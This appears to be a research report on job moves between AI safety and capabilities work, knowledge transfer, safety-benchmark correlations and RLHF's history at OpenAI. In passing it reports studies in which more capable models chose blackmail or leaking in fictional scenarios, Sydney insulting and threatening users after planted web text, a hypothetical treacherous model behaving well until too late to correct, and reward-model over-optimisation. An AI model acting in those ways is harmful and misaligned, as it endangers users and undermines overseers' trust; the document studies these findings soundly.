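The two columns measure different things. OpenAI and Meta kept nearly the same share of their recruits, but OpenAI had almost twice as many arrivals per departure, probably because it was growing faster. Growth also makes Anthropic's figures look better. Zeki estimates that its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, so many of them have hardly had time to leave. DeepMind's ratio has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, but the company was still gaining technical staff in 2026.

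Zeki also followed the people who left DeepMind in the past twelve months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The figures don't show which of these moves, if any, were between safety and capabilities roles. Zeki groups all "members of technical staff" with research scientists and machine-learning engineers. It also sorts people by expertise, but the fields Nolan lists, such as language models, computer vision and robotics, do not include safety.

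Retention figures also don't capture moves within a company. Someone who transfers from a lab's alignment team to its pretraining team counts as retained. SignalFire (2026) has no new retention figures for the labs, but it breaks down the staff of six of them by function. Recruiting and human resources make up 9.2 per cent, finance 5.1 per cent and legal 2.3 per cent. It gives no figure for safety. The report excludes Meta's AI division because LinkedIn does not list it separately from the rest of Meta.

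### Why a net flow needs both directions

Clay's 30 fellows, even if all of them had capabilities roles, would be a net loss to safety only if fewer than 30 people had moved the other way. People do move the other way, including the product engineers whom labs reassign to safety implementation. The quantity of interest is:

net loss to safety = moves from safety to capabilities − moves from capabilities to safety

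Both terms have to cover the same companies and period and use the same definition of a safety role. The count of moves also has to include returns. According to Fletcher and Khan, three researchers who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab went back together in January 2026. In a count that ended in 2025, they would appear as permanent departures.

Lists of where recruits come from cover only arrivals, not departures. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, ranks Google, Meta and Stripe as the main sources of recruits to Anthropic. Internal transfers are the main source at Google DeepMind. Some of those recruits must have moved from product engineering into safety, but the ranking doesn't show how many.

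An analyst with data on both arrivals and departures can still mistake a net gain for a net loss. Zeki described DeepMind as having a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, because they made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left in the past year and only 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But more people joined than left. At two arrivals per departure, every 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 joiners about 31, a net gain of 12. The number of specialists would shrink only if there were fewer than about 1.2 arrivals per departure.

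Company size causes a similar problem. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Its researchers said they expected some of this because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. If one company has five times as many engineers as another, and every engineer is equally likely to switch, five people will join the smaller company for each one who goes the other way, even though neither company is more attractive.

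Capabilities staff greatly outnumber safety staff. The field-wide tally of September 2025 found about 600 people in technical safety, while Zeki tracks 20,900 technical staff, most of whom presumably work on capabilities. If 5 per cent of the 600 moved to capabilities in a year, safety would lose 30 people. About one in 700 of Zeki's technical staff would have to move to safety to offset that loss. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain only one or two such people. Studying all 20,900 would capture more of these moves, but wrongly marking 1 per cent of the staff as new to safety would add about 200 moves that never happened.

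SignalFire, Zeki, and Li and colleagues count moves in both directions, but only between companies. Clay separates explicit safety teams from the rest of a lab, but follows only people who had done a fellowship. No published dataset appears to count moves in both directions between safety and capabilities roles.

The cheapest way to build a dataset of these career moves would probably be to repeat the Glass.ai search that found 373 safety staff at four labs. Comparing lists of names from a year apart would show who had joined and who had left, and public profiles would often show where they had come from or gone. Two coders could classify the roles separately, using the same written definition, and measure how often they disagreed. They would still miss transfers that don't change a person's public title, which only the labs' own personnel records could show.

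## Measured knowledge transfer when researchers change jobs

A researcher who changes employers may teach her new colleagues nothing new or save them a year of failed experiments, and a count of job moves doesn't distinguish between the two. Economists have tried to measure this knowledge transfer since the 1990s, often in the semiconductor industry, where patents provide a public record of who built on whose ideas.

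### What a researcher can take to a new employer

Suppose a researcher leaves one lab's alignment team after three years and joins a rival lab. The rival could already read her published papers, but she might bring unpublished work, such as code, internal reports and half-finished experiments. She also brings tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down. For example, someone who has kept a large training run stable knows which odd readings to ignore and which mean the run is about to fail. Colleagues mostly learn this by working beside that person.

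A researcher who changes jobs also knows which approaches worked at her old lab. This can be useful even without the details, because a lab that knows a method succeeded elsewhere can keep paying for experiments it might otherwise abandon. Knowing which approaches failed also saves the new lab money.

A researcher who changes jobs also brings useful contacts. She knows which former colleagues are good at their jobs and which are unhappy in them, and she can recruit them or call them with questions. If she is well known, her name also attracts staff and investors, though her reputation contains no technical knowledge.

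Employers try to limit this knowledge transfer mainly with confidentiality agreements, which forbid former employees to disclose secrets, and non-compete clauses, which forbid them to work for a competitor for a set period.

| What moves | Effect of a confidentiality agreement | Effect of an enforceable non-compete |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished documents, code and results | Forbids it, and copied files can serve as evidence | Delays their use |
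| Tacit knowledge | Little, since general skill belongs to the worker | Delays it, and some goes out of date |
| News that an approach works | Forbids telling, but breaches are hard to detect | Delays it, often until the news is public |
| Contacts | Little, though a separate clause may restrict recruiting | Delays recruitment, not conversation |
| Reputation | None | Delays it |

Knowledge that an approach works is the hardest kind to contain when a researcher changes jobs. In a planning meeting, she may argue for one option without mentioning her old job. Her colleagues can't tell whether she is relying on her own judgement or remembering what worked there, and she may not be sure herself.

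California law voids almost all non-competes for employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Labs in California therefore rely mainly on confidentiality, which protects documents much better than know-how. English courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### Patent citations as a trace of knowledge

A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on. If an engineer moves from firm A to firm B, and B's patents then cite A's more often, some knowledge may have moved with the engineer.

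*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) applied this idea to important semiconductor inventions. It examined whether later patents citing an invention tended to come from the same region as the invention, and it tracked major patent holders as they moved between firms. Citations clustered locally only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley. Regions where engineers moved more often between local firms tended to have more localised citations.

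The result fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge between firms, but it could also arise because firms hire people who already work on similar things. If two neighbouring companies both design memory chips, they will cite each other's patents and hire each other's staff even if no recruit passes on anything useful. Comparing regions doesn't fully remove this problem, because a region full of similar firms would have more citations between firms and more moves between them.

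Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, came closer to separating the knowledge recruits bring from their new employer's general interest in the technology. They studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for firms abroad. The recruits drew on their old employer's ideas more often than did colleagues who had never worked for that employer. Both groups worked for the same new firm, so that firm's general interest can't explain the gap.

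Song and colleagues also used negative binomial regressions, a standard method for counts such as citations, to find out when hiring transferred more knowledge. Transfer was more likely under three conditions:

- The hiring firm was less path dependent, meaning less tied to its own earlier line of work.
- The engineer's expertise was distant from what the firm already knew.
- The engineer worked outside the firm's core technology.

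Song and colleagues found that citations were more common when the recruit's expertise was distant from the firm's. This condition is the most useful for the sorting problem because, if similarity between firms were producing the citations, they should be most common when the recruit and the firm already worked on the same things.

A stricter design compares how often the new firm cites the recruit's old patents with how often it cites similar patents by an engineer who didn't move. Suppose citations of the recruit's patents rose from two a year before the hire to six afterwards, while citations of the other engineer's rose from two to four. Subtracting the general rise leaves two extra citations a year to attribute to the hire. If both come from the recruit's own new patents, the firm has gained someone who uses her old ideas, but her colleagues haven't necessarily learned them.

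Even this comparison depends on finding a good match for the person who moved, which is hard. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, shows that the kind of knowledge inventors had built up there, including the quality of their work, affected the chance that another firm would hire them away. A rival may therefore have hired an inventor partly because the inventor's ideas were about to spread anyway.

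### Knowledge that flows back, or fails to arrive

A firm that loses an engineer can also learn from the move. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them, and this did not require any employee to return. The knowledge probably travels through old friendships. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) began their study of inventors who moved abroad with a similar conjecture, that colleagues form ties and those ties carry knowledge.

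Hiring can also change a firm's products and strategy, as well as its technology. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reviews earlier research that found semiconductor firms adopted product strategies from their recruits, and mutual fund companies developed more innovative products after hiring.

But many firms hire clever people without changing how they work. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research by Pham and co-authors on how well the parts of a company's existing approach fit together. Where they fit closely, staff may resist a newcomer's methods, and the rest of the organisation keeps working against them. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding about path dependence. A frontier lab with a settled way of training models might gain little from a recruit whose method would require changing several other parts of its process.

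### Changes in non-compete law

Changes in non-compete law offer another way around the sorting problem. A firm that wants a rival's technology will read the rival's patents and try to hire its engineers, so reading and hiring are correlated whether or not the engineers teach the firm anything. A new non-compete law changes hiring for reasons unrelated to any firm's research plans.

Comparing places with different laws is a weaker version of the same idea. Fallick and colleagues (2006, cited in Breschi and Lenzi, 2010) found a significantly higher rate of job changes among college-educated workers in California's computer industry. California's ban on non-competes may be part of the reason, but the number of computer companies within driving distance of one another may be too.

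Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when legislators rewriting competition law repealed the state's long-standing ban on enforcing non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes, before and after the change. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employer, especially those whose skills were specific to their firm or who worked in a narrow technical field.

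This is good evidence that non-competes reduce moves, but measuring knowledge takes a further step:

citations per move = change in citations between firms ÷ change in moves between firms

If a new law cut moves from 100 a year to 90, and citations between the same firms fell from 1,000 to 980, each lost move would account for two lost citations. This calculation assumes that the law affected citations only by preventing moves. That is a strong assumption, because a firm that expects to keep its staff may also spend more on research or share more information with them.

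The Michigan specialists are relevant to AI because someone who knows how to train very large models also has a narrow speciality that only a few employers can fully use. A non-compete would therefore restrict that person more than it would an ordinary programmer, though labs in California can't use non-competes.

### Researchers who left universities for companies

The largest of these studies on AI researchers covers moves from universities to companies, not between safety and capabilities roles. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs careers from the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. Excluding people with short or old publication records left 60,701 researchers, of whom 4,751 (8 per cent) had started at a university and moved to a company.

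In a given year, researchers who had published on deep learning, the neural-network methods behind current AI, were about 76 per cent more likely to move to a company than others of similar seniority, gender and field. (This converts a coefficient of 0.568 in a model of the yearly chance of moving.) The difference fell to about 19 per cent with added controls for citations, output and professional connections. Highly cited researchers were also more likely to move. As at IBM, this selection problem would make a simple comparison of people who moved with people who stayed badly misleading.

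Jurowetzki and colleagues therefore paired each person who moved with an academic who never did. The two had the same gender and main field, similar numbers of papers and citations per year, and equally long records. The team assigned the academic an artificial moving date at the same point in their career, then compared how each person's citation rank changed around their moving date. The rank runs from 0 for the least cited researcher that year to 1 for the most cited.

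Moving to a company raised a researcher's rank by about five percentage points relative to the matched academic. In a model where the effect could change over time, the initial gain was eight points and shrank by 0.7 points a year. At that rate, it would disappear after about eleven years.

The gain shrinks over time, possibly because companies steer recruits towards work that matters less to outsiders, or because recruits become less productive. The initial gain could come from the extra computing power, well-known co-authors and press office that a company offers, even if the researcher taught the company nothing. The study measures how moving affected the researcher's influence, whereas a rival lab would want to know how much the company learned from the researcher.

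The study also depends on people continuing to publish. Someone who joined a company and never wrote another paper would still look like an academic, or would drop out of the sample. That might be tolerable for a period when Google published heavily, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of frontier labs today, where a researcher who moves from alignment to pretraining may publish nothing about the new job. Another weakness is that Jurowetzki and colleagues do not limit the yearly averages they used for matching to the years before the move. If the averages include later years, the researchers were matched partly on the effect the study was trying to measure.

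### How closely safety scores follow capability scores

Whether a safety researcher's move to a capabilities role helps capabilities work depends on how much of her knowledge is useful there. Nobody has measured this directly. The closest large body of data is about models rather than people, and can be used to test whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. Their title is a name for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The method has three steps:

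1. Give every model the same capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Put the scores in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If vⱼ is the weight on benchmark j, the capability score of model i is Σⱼ Bᵢⱼvⱼ.
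3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. Then calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed.

A single capability score summarized the capability benchmarks reasonably well, accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation across them. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues reported that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, as a reference point for step 3, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

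| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
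| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Three sets of attacks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes GPQA, a science exam, because its creators hoped people would use it to study how to supervise stronger models. WMDP is almost certain to correlate negatively with capability, since a model loses safety points for each correct answer about biology, chemistry or hacking.

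Two benchmarks can also measure the same property and give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (P − C)² + average of P(1 − P)

Here C is the model's stated confidence and P is how often it is right at that confidence. If a model's stated confidence is always 60 per cent and it is right 60 per cent of the time, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model with 90 per cent confidence that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Lower is better, so the stronger model looks much better, even though both are perfectly calibrated. In the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure based only on the first term.

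### What later benchmark studies found

The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from a fairly small number of models that are now old. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.64, and a correlation of 0.79 has an interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.90. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related. The high correlations are probably high despite this uncertainty, but the low ones could be moderate.

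Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis, and largely confirmed the earlier result. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

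Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, and neither skill could be explained by general capability alone. This exception matters because refusals are a large part of safety staff's work on released models.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks using a language model as the judge produced similar rankings, and that sharing this method predicted similarity better than sharing a subject did. Some of the pattern in *Safetywashing* could therefore come from test format, since TruthfulQA, GPQA and QuALITY are multiple-choice and the jailbreak tests are not. Format can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench has a language model judge free-form answers and still had a correlation of 0.79 with capability.

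Results for agents, which are models that act through software tools, are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

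Wang and colleagues also combined MMLU and GPQA into a single knowledge score. Models with higher scores completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality as judged by users. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes gains in capability and safety as only partly correlated.

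These results mostly agree with a distinction that Ren and colleagues drew cautiously. Scores on tests of knowledge about ethics or truth tend to rise with a model's capability, but scores on tests of its behavior often don't, and more capable models sometimes behave worse.

### Why correlated scores do not show transfer

The data in the table do not show which safety researchers would be most useful to a capabilities team. They do not establish that losing someone who works on truthfulness (0.81) is dangerous, or that losing someone who works on jailbreaks (about −0.3) is harmless.

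A correlation across models shows that whatever makes models differ in capability, which in these data is largely scale, also changes their safety scores. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the computing power used in training, so a company can raise its score by training a bigger model, without employing any truthfulness researchers. The correlation doesn't show that work on truthfulness raises capability, much less that the people who do that work know how to train a bigger model.

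A low correlation also doesn't show that a researcher would bring little useful knowledge to a capabilities role. A researcher who trains models to resist jailbreaks learns to generate training data, run post-training and notice when a change has damaged the model's other abilities. A post-training team would want all of these skills, and the researcher has them regardless of how the models rank on a jailbreak test.

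Ren and colleagues go too far when they discuss oversight. They found that GPQA and QuALITY measure capability, and inferred that many oversight methods developed on such datasets are repackaged ways of improving capability. But a dataset's correlation with capability is a property of its questions. For example, an experiment might use QuALITY to test whether a judge who hasn't read a passage can pick the right answer after hearing two models argue about it. Bigger models are better at reading the passage, but that has no bearing on whether the debate method would improve a model. Some oversight methods probably do advance capabilities, but the evidence has to come from applying them.

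A better test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the safety method and one without, and compare their scores on capability benchmarks. Because the copies are the same size, scale could not explain a difference between them. The test would show whether the method improves capabilities, but it would not measure the inventor's other knowledge.

### What carries over to AI labs

The semiconductor studies' finding that engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs probably holds for AI researchers too, though the size of the effect may differ. Chip engineers in Silicon Valley and AI researchers in San Francisco both work in clusters of rival firms, California law lets them move between those firms, and much of the know-how in both fields is never published.

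The conditions Song and colleagues found may also help predict which moves transfer knowledge. An alignment researcher who joins a rival's established alignment team brings expertise the team already has, so the rival may learn little. A move by the same researcher to a young company with no settled methods and nobody else who has done RLHF at scale meets two of the conditions. Transfer into pretraining is harder to predict because the researcher's expertise is distant from pretraining, which favours transfer, but pretraining is a lab's core technology, which makes transfer less likely.

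Knowledge can also flow back to a researcher's old employer. A move between labs, such as Geoffrey Irving's to DeepMind, could inform both employers if the researcher keeps talking to old colleagues. Similarly, a fellow from a safety programme who joins a lab may send useful knowledge back to safety groups outside it, subject to the lab's confidentiality rules. Counting only what the lab gains would leave out what those groups learn.

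The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI labs. Patents record inventions that a company chose to disclose, usually after some years, while AI labs can copy a good idea within months and may never publish it. The citation gain that Jurowetzki and colleagues measured is weak evidence of a lab's progress. None of these mobility studies sorts people or patents by whether the work was for safety, so none can show whether a move between safety and capabilities roles transfers more or less knowledge than an ordinary job change.

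Measuring knowledge transfer between these roles would require records that only the labs have. A lab's code history shows who wrote each training method and who later reused it. An analyst could match each recruit from a safety role with a recruit from a capabilities role who has similar experience, then compare how much of each recruit's early code was used in the next model's training run.

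## Case histories of safety research that became core model-building technique

The labs keep their code histories private, but the researchers behind a few methods have described much of how those methods developed. RLHF is the best-documented case. OpenAI's safety team began developing it in 2017 as a step towards supervising more capable systems, and the company used it to train ChatGPT five years later.

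### How RLHF works

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may reply with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in January 2022, was a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions instead. OpenAI trained it in three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and a lab can stop there.
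2. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and people ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which of any two answers people would prefer.
3. The first model practised on more prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

In stage 2, the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If people preferred answer a to answer b, training reduces this loss:

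loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer a. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that people prefer a, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, the prediction falls to 27 per cent and the loss rises to 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap, so people don't have to give answers numerical ratings.

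In stage 3, the model earns the score minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the stage 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1. If an answer scores 3.0 and is 20 times as likely as it was under the stage 1 model, the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 2.7. If another answer scores 3.2 but is 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.69 and the net reward is only 2.51.

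The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human preferences and is least accurate on text unlike anything people ranked. Without the penalty, training would push the model toward text that the reward model scores too highly. OpenAI's safety team measured this problem in 2020 while training models to summarise Reddit posts. As the team let a model drift further from its starting point, the reward model's scores kept rising even after human readers began to like the summaries less.

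### From the safety team to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano gives a first-hand history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align a capable system was for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate its actions, and for the lab to train it on those evaluations. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a treacherous system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on fixes for these problems, but most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical to begin with. He worked on RLHF partly to get people interested in the fixes.

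When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The resulting paper, written with researchers at DeepMind, showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

Researchers next applied RLHF to language models, but progress was slow. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype using an older kind of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined that summer and wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined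 the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over the original team.

The method and some of the people working on it moved from a safety team to a product team within the same company, so a dataset of employers would not record these transfers.

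### The 1.3-billion-parameter result

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes. The best-known finding is that labellers preferred answers from the smallest, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the smaller model because it did what people asked.

The losing model was plain GPT-3, without any fine-tuning on demonstrations. It is easy to confuse with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had been through stage 1, because the paper's main chart shows how often labellers preferred each model to that one. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo quotes the finding against Christiano and adds in brackets that the losing GPT-3 had received supervised fine-tuning. He seems to have mixed up the two models.

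The mistake affects Ngo's argument that RLHF does far more than imitation, because InstructGPT was trained with both and plain GPT-3 with neither. The factor of 100 therefore measures their combined effect. Other results in the paper separate the two. Plain GPT-3 did worst, a carefully written prompt helped, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and RLHF did best. RLHF therefore improved on imitation, but the factor of 100 doesn't show by how much.

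Beth Barnes raised a different objection, that InstructGPT probably overfitted to its labellers, learning the tastes of the people who then judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, then conceded in the comments that it could bring the factor of 100 "a long way down". OpenAI had also tested the models on labellers who had supplied no training data and found that they had similar preferences, which answers part of Barnes's objection.

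### WebGPT

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Ngo recalls that several researchers who cared about alignment, in particular Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, joined the project because Schulman argued that this would make the model more honest. Results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gave his argument some support, since WebGPT did better than GPT-3, though still worse than people.

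A commenter on Ngo's essay, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good reason to expect the project to help.

As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team at around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, which made a good product. OpenAI kept these but dropped the browser, the one part the honesty argument depended on, because it was unreliable. This shows that a project's safety rationale may be a poor guide to what a company will later take from it. It doesn't show that anyone offered the honesty argument in bad faith in 2021, since nobody on the project could have known which parts would survive.

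This account of the inheritance relies on the memories of Ngo and an unnamed colleague. It is plausible, and nobody in the long comment thread disputes it, but OpenAI's code would be better evidence.

### Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3

RLHF needs a good language model to work on, and people with safety motives also helped to supply one. GPT-1 was mostly Radford and Ilya Sutskever's work. According to Ngo, Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, arguing in large part that bigger models would help alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving gave the writer Sebastian Mallaby a more practical reason, saying that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided to make the models stronger.

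Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Ngo believes Amodei was motivated by extending OpenAI's lead over China as well as by alignment.

Accounts conflict over who supported aggressive scaling. Mallaby names Christiano, Amodei and Irving as supporters. But Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes Christiano opposed the strategy internally. Ngo had also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. He retracted the criticism after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one reported hearing that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. These are recollections of arguments held six or seven years earlier, mostly in private, and some of the remaining details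 are probably wrong.

Scaling is a better example than RLHF of safety-motivated people speeding up AI. Christiano himself thinks the big argument that such people did harm rests on their part in training language models, not on RLHF. But the transformer, the network design behind all these models, came from language researchers at Google, and Radford's work on pretraining had no connection with alignment. The safety-motivated staff contributed the engineering to build a much larger model and the conviction that it was worth paying for.

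### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, since imitation worked nearly as well and other quick fixes could close much of the remaining gap. Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, was baffled, because he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and the most successful AI product ever released.

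Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He also thought that ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that was easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues.

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and then, a few days before ChatGPT, text-davinci-003. Commenters worked out from OpenAI's documentation that the first model learned by imitating answers that reviewers had rated highly, while the second learned by reinforcement against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. This is about the closest thing to an experiment in the public record, but it is a poor one because OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data or other methods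 between the two models. The earlier model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison is between two ways of using feedback and is weak evidence about training without it.

The other comparison is with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took it as showing what happens when a company uses the next best thing to RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. Ngo repeats the point and states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, but Habryka based that claim on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. Sydney also read live web pages, and users planted text on the web to provoke it, which ChatGPT's users could not do. If Gwern guessed right, Sydney is decent evidence that RLHF makes a product easier to control in public, a benefit that average scores on ordinary tasks would not show.

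Christiano and Habryka also tried to quantify the harm. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this unreasonable, but their views were much closer once it became clear that Habryka was assuming a worldwide total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, of which $10 billion is only 2 to 5 per cent.

| What sped up AI | Whose guess | Size |
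|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| The whole AI safety community | A commenter replying to Ngo | 2 to 4 years at most |

The two guesses about ChatGPT differ mostly because Habryka thought each dollar it attracted would do three to five times as much to hasten very capable AI as the average dollar spent on AI. He expected more of that money to go to companies aiming directly at that goal. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or 4 to 8 weeks on his figures, while Christiano would credit it with much less.

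These are all guesses. The two about ChatGPT date from early 2023, when neither Christiano nor Habryka could know how much money would follow. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after learning that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

### Whether RLHF was worth doing

Even a large acceleration might be justified, and Christiano thinks the work brought real benefits. Researchers can hardly study how RLHF fails until somebody has built it. Harder methods such as debate need the same parts, especially a reward learned from an expensive judge. He argues that without practical experience, alignment researchers would also dismiss workable plans as too complicated. He added that avoiding RLHF would have created what the field calls an overhang, where holding back progress now makes it faster later.

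The objection Christiano finds most compelling is that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that work at small scale. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Most of the follow-up work didn't function well on models as small as GPT-3, so the early start led to less safety research than he had planned. This objection seems stronger than the one about ChatGPT's profits, because it doesn't depend on how much RLHF accelerated anything.

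Ngo is harsher about the follow-up to the RLHF papers. They were meant as a first step towards better supervision, and he says the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled work on the problem, and neither went very far.

### Ngo's thesis

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* he uses this history to argue more broadly that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He blames a style of argument he calls pragmatic alignment, in which people justified projects by their expected consequences. Those consequences are so hard to check that a clever person can defend almost anything, and colleagues were too polite to say when they thought someone was rationalising.

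In the comments he gives an account of how this happened, which he admits is very stylised. Type 1 research attacks the hard parts of alignment directly, type 2 aims to make type 1 possible, and type 3 aims to make type 2 possible. Christiano's theoretical work was type 1, his RLHF work was type 2, and Amodei's scaling was type 3. Because nobody publicly challenged the links in this chain, people came to treat each new step as a central example of alignment work. This account is more useful than the slogan about lost meaning because it suggests asking of any safety project how many steps separate it from the problem it is meant to solve, and whether anyone has done the work it was meant to make possible.

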